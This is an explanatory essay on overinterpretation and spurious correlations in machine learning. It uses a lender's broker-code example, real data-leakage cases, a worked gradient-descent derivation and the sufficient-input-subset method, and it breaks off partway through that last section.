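# Overinterpretation in machine learning: when models rely on spurious correlations instead of business-meaningful variables

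## What overinterpretation means and when a variable counts as spurious

Overinterpretation occurs when a machine-learning model makes a confident decision from input that gives a person no good reason for it. Researchers named the problem in image classifiers, but it also concerns banks, insurers and retailers. Their models may ignore the variables that staff carefully designed and rely on something that merely correlated with the outcome in past records. Such a correlation is usually called spurious, although researchers disagree about what makes it so.

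A lender might train a model on several years of old loans to predict which applicants will default, or stop repaying. For each applicant, the model receives total debt, yearly income, the debt-to-income ratio, the number of late payments on earlier loans, and a code for the broker who brought in the application. The ratio is an engineered feature, a column that people compute from raw data to express something they know about the domain. In this case, they know that a given debt is harder to repay on a small income. The broker code is in the table only because the application form has a box for it.

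Two years ago, broker 17 ran a sales campaign offering a three-month payment holiday, and many of the borrowers it attracted defaulted when the holiday ended. The campaign is over and the broker now brings in the same kind of applicant as everyone else, but all of its loans in the training data come from the campaign. Among borrowers in that data with a moderate ratio and no late payments, 20% of broker 17's clients defaulted, compared with 4% of the others. The lender declines anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 15%. If the model relies on the broker code, the lender will therefore decline a new applicant with sound finances because of a payment holiday that the applicant was never offered.

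### From images to tables

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say that a classifier overinterprets when it finds "strong class-evidence in regions of an image that contain no semantically salient ...". A semantically salient feature is one that means something to a person looking at the picture. They open with a skin cancer model that did very well on test images but based its decisions on rulers, which dermatologists had laid beside moles they already suspected were cancerous. In their own experiments, image models stayed confident after the researchers blanked out nearly all of each picture.

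The definition of overinterpretation can apply to data other than images. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), a study of models that process program code, keeps the definition but replaces "regions of an image" with "input". The method behind the image experiments is also general. In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues look for the smallest set of input features that suffices for a model's decision, and they tried this on text, images and genomic data. None of these studies tested business variables such as a debt-to-income ratio, and applying the definition to them requires two adjustments.

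One difference is that a column in a table has a name and values anyone can read, such as "broker 17", whereas a scatter of leftover pixels looks like nothing. Even so, the broker code gives no reason to expect default. It belongs with the ruler, the example Carter and colleagues lead with, because both have a real statistical link to the outcome but no bearing on the question at hand. This comparison may seem like a stretch, since Carter and colleagues distinguish their pixel patterns from earlier work on models that read source tags in photographs, on the ground that people can interpret a tag, but a ruler is just as easy to interpret.

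The other adjustment is to replace high confidence with a score that crosses the lender's cutoff. Carter and colleagues often worked with image models that gave one answer a probability of 99% or more. Default is rare, so a credit model almost never predicts it with a probability that high, and the lender acts on much lower ones. Suppose the lender masks debt, income, ratio and late payments by replacing each with an uninformative value, such as its average, and leaves only the broker code. If the score is still near 20%, the code alone was enough for a refusal, and the model has overinterpreted it.

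### Overfitting, adversarial examples and leakage

Overfitting is the concept closest to overinterpretation, and Carter and colleagues tell the two apart by test accuracy, which overfitting lowers. An overfitted credit model might memorise that a borrower with an income of 41,730 and a debt of 9,112 defaulted. That detail doesn't help predict the loans held back for testing, so the test score drops and the developers notice. Relying on the broker code doesn't lower the score in this way. If the lender sets aside a random fifth of its old loans as a test set, that fifth also contains campaign loans, and the code predicts default there just as it did in training. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) uses the term more loosely, calling it overfitting when a model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This usage doesn't separate faults that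 an ordinary test set would expose from those it would miss, a difference that matters in practice.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, as when a fraudster adds eleven dollars to a reported income after discovering that this changes the model's decision. Overinterpretation can occur without any alteration, as it does with Broker 17's new client. Carter and colleagues found their patterns in unmodified parts of real images. They found overinterpretation even in a model trained to resist adversarial changes, so defending against tampering does not eliminate it.

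Leakage is a fault in the data. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". For the lender, this could be a column that counts calls from the collections department. Staff fill it in only after a borrower has missed payments, so a model trained on it would perform very well on old loans, but the column would be empty for every new applicant. The broker code, by contrast, is on the form from the first day. Leakage can occur without overinterpretation, since the collections column would make sense to a loan officer. The two can also occur together. The ruler reflects a suspicion that a doctor had already formed, so it is also leaked information if the tool is meant to screen patients before a doctor sees them.

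The word also has a second, unrelated use. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) describes people "over-interpreting" model explanations. In a study of 200 participants, readers inferred things that the explanations did not convey.

### What makes a variable meaningful to a business

It takes some work to define what makes the debt-to-income ratio meaningful and the broker code not, even if the difference seems obvious. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on practical experience in five fields. One was child welfare, where social workers used a predicted risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model was a simple linear one with more than 400 hand-made features, worded in natural language, but it still confused the social workers. Most of their confusion and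 distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. One expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the predicted risk considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective".

Zytek and colleagues then reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition. They proposed replacing the single word with a list of separate properties. For the lender's two columns, the properties that go beyond formatting and phrasing come out like this:

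| Property | What it requires | Debt-to-income ratio | Broker code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Yes | Yes, in the old loans |
| Readable | Users can tell what the label refers to | Yes | Yes, with the broker's name in place of the number |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that users can reason about | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe that it relates to the outcome | Yes | No |
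| Abstract concept | Experts combine raw columns into an idea they already use | Yes | No |
| Trackable | Users can trace a value back to the raw data | Yes | Yes |
| Simulatable | Users can recompute the value themselves | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who checked only that every column was readable and traceable would approve the broker code. The code isn't an abstract concept, but that isn't a defect, since a plain count of late payments isn't one either. The row that matters is "meaningful", which Zytek and colleagues distinguish from "predictive". Some features predict through a spurious correlation, and some that seem as if they should matter predict nothing. An expert's explanation of a variable is a reason to expect a link, but the data may not show one.

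For a business, the variable must also be available when the decision is made, which rules out the collections calls, however meaningful they are. Its link to the outcome should also last. Zytek and colleagues treat causal properties as a separate discussion, so their list does not cover durability, but the lender needs it. A heavy debt burden will strain household budgets next year as it did last year, while a link that depends on a finished campaign will not last. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which advises US banks, touches on both the expert's reason and the durable link. It recommends input from a model's users for "business context and practical insights", and it lists out-of-time testing, which uses data from a later period than the training data, among the ways to check a model.

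### The dispute over "spurious"

One camp defines a spurious feature purely by how it behaves. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study models that choose the best optimisation algorithm for a numerical problem, but their definition fits any predictor. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and compare training with deployment, the period of real use. With *y* for the outcome, their two conditions amount to:

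$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}}) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_{\text{core}})$$

A spurious feature improves predictions during training, even when the core features are already known, but adds nothing during deployment. The broker code fits this definition. Among old borrowers with the same ratio and a clean record, knowing the broker raised the estimated default rate from 4% to 20%, while among new ones it stays at 4% whoever the broker is. On this account, shortcut learning means that a predictor relies on spurious features.

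Because the comparison holds the core features fixed, a column may correlate with default among new applicants and still be spurious. If broker 17 served a poorer district, its clients would default more often, but their debts and incomes might already account for that. An engineered feature such as the debt-to-income ratio cannot count as spurious under this definition if debt and income are both core features, because the ratio then adds no information in training or in deployment.

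*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes a similar distinction between training and test data, but focuses on tasks where the core features perfectly determine the label in the training set. In credit they do not, because some people with low ratios lose their jobs and default, so a broker code can still improve predictions on the old loans.

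A behavioural definition is useful because facts can settle whether it applies. Tanaka and colleagues were able to create the deployment conditions themselves. Some optimisation algorithms use only the order of the values they receive, so stretching those values with any increasing function leaves the algorithms' behaviour unchanged. Stretching the values this way reduced one model's R², a measure of how well predictions track the outcome (1 is perfect), from 0.85 to 0.23. The test didn't require anyone to judge whether a feature made sense. A lender can't create deployment conditions this way and must wait for later loans or reason about what they will look like.

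The opposing view is that calling a variable spurious also involves judgement. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers and analysed 65 of them closely. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, and some machine-learning work uses a similar definition. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, calls a feature spurious when it helps to predict a concept that could be present without it. But most machine-learning researchers cannot intervene to test what causes what. According to Bell and Wang, they use four other standards instead: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm.

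Bell and Wang give the example of a pneumonia model that used a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays, which technicians at different hospitals place in slightly different spots. One could raise four different objections: the token has nothing to do with lungs, the model will fail at other hospitals, no physician diagnoses this way, or patients may suffer. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intended.

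*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines spurious correlations in terms of the intended task. The task determines which features are relevant, and any correlation between another feature and the target is spurious, even if it is strong and holds in the real world. For example, waterbirds do live near water, but a watery background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task were to classify them by habitat, the birds' features would be spurious instead.

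Bell and Wang's best argument against a purely behavioural definition is that someone has to specify the deployment conditions. If a correlation had to hold in every possible future, all correlations would be spurious, since each one fails in some possible future. They are right, and the formula of Tanaka and colleagues does not remove this choice, because it takes the deployment distribution as given. But the choice is a forecast that can be proved wrong by next year's loans, unlike a judgement that a variable is harmful.

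Judgements of harm should therefore have their own name. Bell and Wang describe filters for abusive comments. Mentions of minority groups have a real and stable correlation with abuse online, and a filter that relies on it penalises innocent mentions. A lender could have the same problem with a neighbourhood column that reliably predicts default and stands in for ethnicity. Out-of-time testing would never flag the column. Calling it spurious suggests that fresher data would help, but the objection to using a stand-in for ethnicity would remain even with perfect data.

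### A stable predictor that nobody can explain

None of these standards supports using the broker code, so that example doesn't help us choose between them. A harder case is a column that keeps predicting well for no known reason. Suppose the lender finds that the length of the employer's name, as typed on the form, predicts default. The pattern has held in each of the last ten years and in every region, among applicants with the same debt, income and late payments. Selbst and Barocas discuss a similar real finding, in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs.

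If the pattern continues, the length of an employer's name is not spurious under Tanaka and colleagues' definition, and the lender loses accuracy by leaving it out. It is almost certainly spurious on a causal definition, since a long employer name doesn't cause anyone to default. Under Bell and Wang's four standards, the variable generalises, but no loan officer would use it. The developer decides whether it is relevant, and whether it is harmful is unknown until someone checks which applicants have employers with long names.

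Selbst and Barocas say such cases may be "strange, but legitimate", and show that people apply opposite default rules to them. Engineers who inspect a model for errors tend to remove what looks plainly wrong and keep the rest. Some legal scholars would reverse the burden of proof. If a hiring model relies on musical taste, one proposal would presume that the feature is a proxy for membership of a protected group unless the employer shows otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown third factor might explain the link just as well.

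US regulators have given lenders mixed signals about how much theory should matter. *Keeping Fintech Fair* (2017), an article in the Federal Reserve periodical Consumer Compliance Outlook, includes "Is there a nexus with creditworthiness?" among its questions about new kinds of data. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance puts less emphasis on theory, stating that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical for others.

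A medical case that Selbst and Barocas retell gives the stronger argument for wanting to know why a correlation exists. A model trained on hospital records associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The records were accurate: patients with asthma came to hospital earlier, and staff gave them faster and closer attention. The pattern would have passed any test on later data as long as doctors kept treating these patients as urgent. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have removed the care that produced the pattern. Whether a correlation holds after deployment can depend on how people use the predictions, and past stability does not show what effect that use will have. Someone who knew why the correlation existed could have seen the danger beforehand.

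It is therefore best to treat an explanation as evidence that a link will last, and to leave it out of the definition of "spurious". If name length has predicted well for ten years, that record is some evidence that the link will last. It is weaker evidence than the same record with an explanation, because without one nobody can tell which change in the world, or in the lender's own conduct, would end the pattern.

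This also separates overinterpretation from spuriousness. A model that refuses applicants on name length alone overinterprets, because a person would see no reason for refusal in that column, but under the behavioural definition it relies on nothing spurious. Carter and colleagues do not separate the two terms, and call their pixel patterns spurious while showing that the patterns generalise to test images. In Bell and Wang's terms, they apply the standard of human-likeness, whereas Tanaka and colleagues apply that of generalisation.

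## How a model comes to rely on the wrong variable

A lender's model will refuse people because of their broker only if the lender's data includes the broker, a spurious feature, and training gives it weight although better columns are available. Ordinary business records contain many spurious features, and training can favour one of them even when the intended variable, the one experts expect to drive the outcome, is the better predictor.

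### How spurious features get into business data

Broker 17's campaign is invented, but Gazelle.com, an online legwear shop, ran real ones. It gave its data from early 2000 to KDD-Cup, a yearly data-mining competition, where one task was to describe customers who spent more than $12 on an average order. Kohavi, Brodley and colleagues (2000) write in *KDD-Cup 2000 Organizers’ Report* that many participants noticed a link between heavy spending and agreeing to receive email from the shop. Keen customers might do both, but the email answer was largely a stand-in for the date a customer registered, because Gazelle had changed the default answer on its form twice. In the same weeks, the shop ran a television advertisement and several discount promotions, and the mix of websites sending it visitors changed.

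The way records are selected for a dataset can create a spurious correlation. In Data Skeptic's podcast interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote *Leakage in data mining*, recalls research at Amazon that used people's purchases in other categories to predict whether they would buy jewellery. The best candidates were people who had bought nothing else. Amazon kept records only of people who had bought something, so anyone with no purchases in other categories must have bought jewellery.

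Selection can make an intended variable look less predictive, as well as make a spurious one look more predictive. A lender, for example, has repayment data only for the people it lent to. Suppose its loan officers used to accept a high debt-to-income ratio only from applicants with a wealthy guarantor. The high-ratio loans in its data are then unusually safe, so a model trained on that data will learn a weaker link between the ratio and repayment than exists among all applicants.

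Records also contain traces of how people collected them. The 2008 KDD-Cup asked teams to find breast cancer in mammograms from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) report in *Medical Data Mining* that the patients' ID numbers predicted cancer. The numbers fell into three ranges. In the lowest range, 36% of 254 patients had cancer, compared with 1% of 414 in the middle range and 1.7% of 1,044 in the highest. Their team, which won the competition, guessed that each range came from a different kind of institution, such as a screening centre or a treatment clinic. The organisers later explained that they had combined patients from different periods to get more cases of cancer.

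Whether a model may use a patient ID depends on why patients have IDs in a particular range. If they were put in that range because they had cancer, the ID revealed the diagnosis. If the ranges matched regions where cancer is more common, Rosset and colleagues would accept the information, although they would rather give the model a column for region. Deleting the ID might not have helped. As Perlich says in the interview, each scanner has its own grey levels, so the image features also indicated where a patient came from.

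People can create a spurious feature while cleaning the data. In another 2008 contest, on predicting pneumonia from hospital records, the organisers deleted the pneumonia code wherever it appeared, so any record that concerned a medical condition but had no diagnosis codes left had to be a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their winning entry reached 0.88 and the runner-up 0.83.

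The team had built a feature to capture the trace, but the model still scored 0.88 without it. The software also built features automatically from the linked tables, and the team concluded that some of these had probably captured the trace. How a column was encoded also mattered. A logistic regression scored 0.80 when the team entered the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity and 0.88 when it entered the number as a category, which lets the model treat "no codes" as a special case. Feature engineering can thus let a simple model use an artefact that it could not use in the raw column.

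Other columns record what a person once decided about the case. *Controlling Leaks*, an article on Statistics.com, mentions a model that predicted prostate cancer from a column called PROSSURG, which recorded whether the patient had undergone prostate surgery. *Common Prototyping Problem*, from the software company C3 AI, describes a less obvious case in the company's own work on electricity theft. An early model did extremely well by using one of scores of work-order codes. Some investigators had been entering that code after a theft to mark a suspect before the official fraud database listed the case.

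A lender might have a box that loan officers tick when an applicant worries them. The tick would probably predict default, because experienced officers notice things that the form doesn't ask about. But if the lender replaces the officers' review with a model that relies on the tick, nobody will tick the box any more.

Finally, a model can come to rely on a column that is filled in or changes after the outcome. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (2016) describes a project to find auto club members who might buy an insurance product. One code appeared for about 25% of clients, all of them buyers. After a long inquiry, the consultants learned that the code gave the type of insurance cancellation, and only someone who has bought a policy can cancel it. In *Lessons and Challenges from Mining Retail E-Commerce Data* (2004), Kohavi, Mason and colleagues point out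 that the amount of tax paid predicts heavy spending because the spending determines the tax. Free shipping can do the same if the shop offers it on orders over $50. mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), a set of notes on a lecture by Perlich, reports that a winning model for finding Amazon's big spenders relied on free shipping.

In a well-known business case, IBM researchers wanted to predict which companies would buy a given IBM product, using what they knew about each company at the end of 2006 and purchases over roughly the following year. They later added text from the companies' websites, which seemed very useful. But according to Rosset and colleagues, the sites were available only in their present form, rather than as they were at the end of 2006. Companies that had bought Websphere, an IBM software product, often mentioned it on their sites, so the word "Websphere"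 seemed to predict a purchase when it more likely resulted from one. The team removed the obvious product names by hand and accepted that subtler clues might remain.

*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Dorais and colleagues, 2026) describes this case as one of archived websites, but the team had no archived pages from 2006. A company's website is a sensible input, and a page saved in 2006 would have been fair to use. The website column was misleading because its contents dated from after the purchase.

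### Why training gives weight to a weaker predictor

A spurious column does no harm if the model ignores it. But a model can use that column even when the intended variable predicts better, because training doesn't compare columns by how often each one predicts correctly. A small example shows what training responds to instead.

Let the label *y* be +1 for a borrower who defaults and −1 for one who repays, with equally many of each. The intended variable *x*₁ is always +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label 80% of the time. The spurious variable *x*₂ is always +2 or −2 and has the label's sign 75% of the time. A logistic regression multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and its sign is the prediction. Training lowers the average logistic loss, which for one borrower is:

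$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}\right)$$

Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts here with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. The push on weight *j* is:

$$-\frac{\partial\, E[\ell]}{\partial w_j} = E\left[\frac{y\,x_j}{1 + e^{\,y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}}\right]$$

At zero weights the denominator is 2 for every borrower, so the push is half the average of *y* times *x*ⱼ. For the intended variable, that average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives a push of 0.3. For the spurious variable, the average is 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1, which gives a push of 0.5. The spurious variable predicts the outcome correctly less often, but it gets a larger push because its values are twice as large.

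A variable's size then affects the score a second time, because the score multiplies each variable by its weight. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the meaningful variable has a weight of 0.03 and contributes 0.03 to the score, while the spurious variable has a weight of 0.05 and contributes 0.10. The spurious variable therefore determines the prediction for the 35% of borrowers for whom the two variables point to different predictions.

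It doesn't stay that way. If the two variables are independent once the label is known, the best possible score adds up the log-odds of each being right. These are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for the intended variable and ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for the spurious one. The intended variable therefore wins in the end, but the spurious one leads for most of the journey:

| Training steps (learning rate 0.1) | Contribution of intended variable | Contribution of spurious variable |
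|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| a little over 80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| at the optimum | 1.39 | 1.10 |

The model predicts 75% of the old borrowers correctly before the crossing and 80% afterwards. If the spurious variable then loses its connection with default, a model from before the crossing is right only half the time, while a model from after the crossing is still right 80% of the time.

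Early stopping, which ends training once progress becomes too slow, can end it before the model relies mainly on the intended variable. The average loss starts at 0.693 and can't go below 0.415. It has already fallen to about 0.425 when the intended variable becomes the main one, so about 96% of the possible improvement comes before that point. A developer who looks only at the loss would see a nearly flat curve and might reasonably stop.

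Regularisation, which discourages large weights, can make the spurious variable's lead permanent. A common form adds a penalty of (λ/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss. Because the spurious variable is twice as large, it can make the same contribution with half the weight, and so with a quarter of the penalty. In this example, once λ exceeds about 0.074, the spurious variable keeps the larger contribution however long training lasts. With a very strong penalty, the ratio of its contribution to the other variable's is 10 to 3, the same as after the first step.

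The lender can easily fix this particular problem by dividing the spurious column by two. The initial pushes then become 0.3 and 0.25, and the intended variable leads from the start. Many teams routinely rescale their columns to a common spread. This matters for a feature such as the debt-to-income ratio, which mostly lies between 0 and 1 and may sit beside an income column in the tens of thousands. A decision tree doesn't need rescaling because it splits a column by the order of its values, not their size.

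Even at the optimum, however, the spurious variable still affects the estimated risk. For a borrower whose intended variable indicates repayment, the model estimates a default risk of about 8% if the spurious variable agrees and 43% if it doesn't. Both are below 50%, so the predicted label is the same, but a lender that refuses anyone above 15% would accept one borrower and refuse the other. That difference in risk was real in the old data, so the estimates were correct for that data and become wrong only when conditions change.

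### When the intended variable is a combination of columns

In a neural network, how easily a feature can be used matters in the way that its size does in some other models, and rescaling the columns doesn't equalise it. Debt and income are of little use separately. Unless the data includes a debt-to-income ratio, the network has to learn the combination from the two columns, whereas it can use a broker code directly.

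LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study an extreme version of this contrast mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small batches of data. Each input in their model is a list of *d* values, each either +1 or −1. The label is the XOR, or "exclusive or", of the first two values, meaning it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value equals the label in a share 1 − λ of cases, where λ is now the share of exceptions rather than a penalty. The remaining values are noise.

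They call the examples where the third value agrees with the label the majority group and the rest the minority group. They prove that, with a probability approaching 1 as *d* grows, training reaches a point where

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

for some large constant *C*. In other words, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong, which is what would happen if it looked only at the third value. It has by then processed roughly as much data as the same kind of network needs to learn the XOR rule when there is no spurious feature.

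Their proof follows the network's weights through training. In a very short first phase, the sign of each neuron's output weight comes to match the sign of its weight on the spurious value. The spurious weight then grows exponentially and soon exceeds the other weights. After that, it keeps growing more slowly, while the weights for the XOR rule remain small. The formula for the push in the lending example helps to explain why. An example that the network already classifies confidently has a large denominator, so it adds almost nothing to the push. Once the network can classify the majority confidently from the spurious feature, only the few minority examples still push hard towards the real rule.

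The theorem applies to a two-layer network that starts with small random weights and trains both layers on fresh batches whose size must grow faster than *d*. The labels must contain no noise. The most restrictive condition is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so that the minority group vanishes as the inputs get longer. Only the analysis of the later phase needs this condition, and the network still learns the spurious feature quickly at first when λ is constant. In that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule too, without forgetting the spurious feature, and splits into separate parts for the two.

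The broker code is far too weak a predictor for the theorem to apply, since 80% of broker 17's comparable clients repaid. Leaked columns come closer to the required strength. For example, every client with an insurance cancellation code had bought insurance, although only some of the buyers had the code. The result also gives a reason to compute the debt-to-income ratio by hand, because a network that receives the ratio as a column doesn't have to learn how to combine debt and income. This extrapolates from a much simpler setting, and LaBonte and Muthukumar did not test it.

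Some newer models for business tables make predictions without training on the user's data. Instead, they receive the new cases together with past cases whose outcomes are known, and predict from these examples, which is called in-context learning. Upendra and colleagues at the software company SAP tested whether this approach is vulnerable to leaked columns. They added columns derived from the outcome to the past cases but not to the new ones, much as the collections calls would be missing for a new loan applicant.

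In one database, three leaked columns in the main table lowered the average score on two tasks from 0.674 to 0.500. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. When Upendra and colleagues put similar columns in a linked table one or two steps away, the scores did not fall (0.688 and 0.691). A second model, tested on 13 tasks, showed a similar pattern, with an average drop of 0.115 for columns in the main table and practically none for those further away. In another database, the columns made no difference wherever they were, but the model was already doing poorly there, and Upendra and colleagues don't count this as evidence of robustness. A leaked column can do damage even if the model doesn't learn it before other variables during training, though its presence doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

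### When ignoring the intended variable costs almost nothing

With enough training, the model in the lending example comes to rely more on the intended variable than on the spurious one, because neglecting the intended variable clearly raises the loss. But how much it raises the loss depends on what information the other columns already provide.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, make this argument about models that answer questions on images. Such models often answer confidently when there is no image, or when the image is the wrong one, a failure known as mirage. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. With *Q* for the question, *V* for the image and *A* for the answer, the difference in average loss is:

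$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the variables after the bar are known. The difference *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds once the question is known. The lowest loss any model can reach is the uncertainty left by the inputs it uses, which is *H*(*A* | *Q*) for the model without the image and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) for the full model. If most questions nearly determine their answers, these two values are nearly equal.

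Ahmed and colleagues checked how often this happens in ten domains, including chest X-rays and scanned documents. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without seeing the image. Showing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. They note that these figures do not estimate the loss gap. Accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, while the loss also depends on how much probability the model gave the correct answer.

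Their conclusion that the training loss cannot identify whether a model uses the image is strictly true only if the gap is zero. If the gap is small but positive, the full model still has the lower loss, and enough data and training should favour it, as they favour the intended variable in the lending example. In practice, developers stop training long before that, and random fluctuations in training can hide a small difference. Developers also add images after training the language part extensively on text, so that part starts close to its best performance and leaves little error for the image part to correct.

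The wide range of accuracy gains also means that the loss gap can't be the whole explanation. Where the image adds 77 points, ignoring it would greatly reduce accuracy. Yet the unmodified models that Ahmed and colleagues tested produced mirages for between 45% and 88% of blank or wrong images. Their other explanation is that the training data contained no such images, so the loss never depended on how a model handled them. One of their results favours this explanation. Adding a loss term that in theory makes ignoring the image suboptimal left mirages near their original level, while training on blank and wrong images reduced them.

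The loss-gap argument carries over to an engineered feature almost unchanged:

$$\text{cost of ignoring the ratio} = I(\text{default};\ \text{ratio} \mid \text{all other columns})$$

If debt and income are both among the other columns, the ratio adds no information, so a flexible model may give the ratio column no weight without losing accuracy. That need not worry the lender, because the model may still use the debt burden by computing it from the two raw columns. Even a linear model can do this if the lender enters the logarithms of debt and income, because subtracting the second from the first gives the logarithm of the ratio. A linear model of the raw amounts can't divide one by the other, so the ratio column can improve its predictions.

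Ignoring every column that measures debt burden, rather than just one, raises a model's loss by an amount that depends on how well the remaining columns predict default. In the earlier example, a model that ignored the intended variable would have an average loss about 0.147 higher than the best model. If a leaked variable that agrees with the label 99% of the time replaces the spurious one, ignoring the intended variable raises the loss by only 0.008, roughly one eighteenth as much, even though the intended variable is as accurate as before. Besides inflating test scores, a leaked column greatly reduces how much a model can lower its loss by using other variables.

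Averaging the loss can also hide the importance of a variable that matters for only a few applicants. Suppose debt burden matters for only 2% of applicants, perhaps those with several large loans. For an outcome with two possible values, knowing the debt ratio can reduce any group's average loss by at most 0.693, so it can reduce the average across all applicants by at most 0.014. The lender may care a great deal about those applicants because their loans are the biggest, but the ordinary loss counts every applicant equally.

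### When several models fit equally well

If the gap is exactly zero, the data give no reason to prefer one model over the other. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but have learned different things. These models may therefore behave differently on other kinds of data.

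Suppose the lender's table also records whether a loan began with a payment holiday, and that every old loan from broker 17 did but no other old loan did. The payment-holiday column and a column for broker 17 are then identical in the old data. One model might put all its weight on the payment holiday, which is a sensible reason to expect trouble when the holiday ends, while another might put all its weight on the broker. Both models give the same prediction for every old borrower, so they score the same on any random test set drawn from those loans.

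The two models give different estimates for an applicant from broker 17 with a moderate ratio, no late payments and no payment holiday. The model that uses the payment holiday estimates a 4% risk of default, and the one that uses the broker estimates 20%. The lender's cutoff is 15%, so it would accept the applicant under the first model and refuse them under the second. A third model might divide the weight equally between the columns. Its estimate would be about 9%, which is halfway between 4% and 20% on the log-odds scale. The applicant would get the loan, but the risk estimate would be more than twice the appropriate one, which could mean a higher interest rate.

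The model the lender gets depends on details unrelated to credit. The squared penalty described earlier tends to split the weight evenly between identical columns on the same scale. A decision tree needs only one of them, and which one it uses may depend on the order of the columns or on a random seed, the number that initialises the software's random choices. If a developer codes the broker column as 0 and 2 and the payment-holiday column as 0 and 1, gradient descent from zero weights will give the broker column more weight.

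More loans from the same period wouldn't show whether the model should use the broker or the payment holiday, because the two columns would still match in every row. A handful of loans from broker 17 without a payment holiday, or from another broker with one, could show this. Until then, the lender needs someone who knows why the campaign's borrowers defaulted to justify choosing the payment holiday.

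## Finding the smallest part of an input that convinces a model

The lender can't tell from test scores whether its model uses the broker or the payment holiday, but it can investigate a single refusal by masking different combinations of the applicant's columns and checking whether the score still crosses the cutoff. A table with 30 columns has more than a billion possible combinations, so the lender needs a search that tries only a few of them. Carter and colleagues published such a search in 2018 and called the combinations it finds sufficient input subsets, or SIS.

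### How the search works

The method applies to any model that turns an input *x* into a number *f*(*x*), such as a risk score, and to any decision that follows when this number reaches a threshold τ. It needs only the model's outputs. The input has *p* features, which may be columns, words or pixels. For a set *S* of features, $x_S$ is the same input with everything outside *S* masked. The search looks for a collection of sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that have no features in common and meet three criteria:

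- Each set is sufficient: $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$.
- No set contains a smaller sufficient set: $f(x_{S'}) < \tau$ for every $S' \subsetneq S_k$.
- The leftover features *R* are not sufficient even together: $f(x_R) < \tau$.

Most models can't accept "unknown" as a value, so Carter and colleagues replace a masked feature with its average in the data. They also considered drawing a random value from other records. In a linear model, both choices change the prediction by the same expected amount, and in their neural networks the difference was small. They preferred the average because it takes less computation and gives the same result every time. Replacing masked features with zeros changed the predictions more, which suggests that zeros carried information. In credit data, for example, an income of zero is very different from an unknown income.

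Broker codes need more care, because averaging codes 1 to 40 gives a number near 20 that doesn't represent a typical broker. The lender could give each broker a yes/no column and mask all 40 columns together as one feature, replacing each column's value with that broker's share of applications. Carter and colleagues similarly treat a pixel's colour values as one feature.

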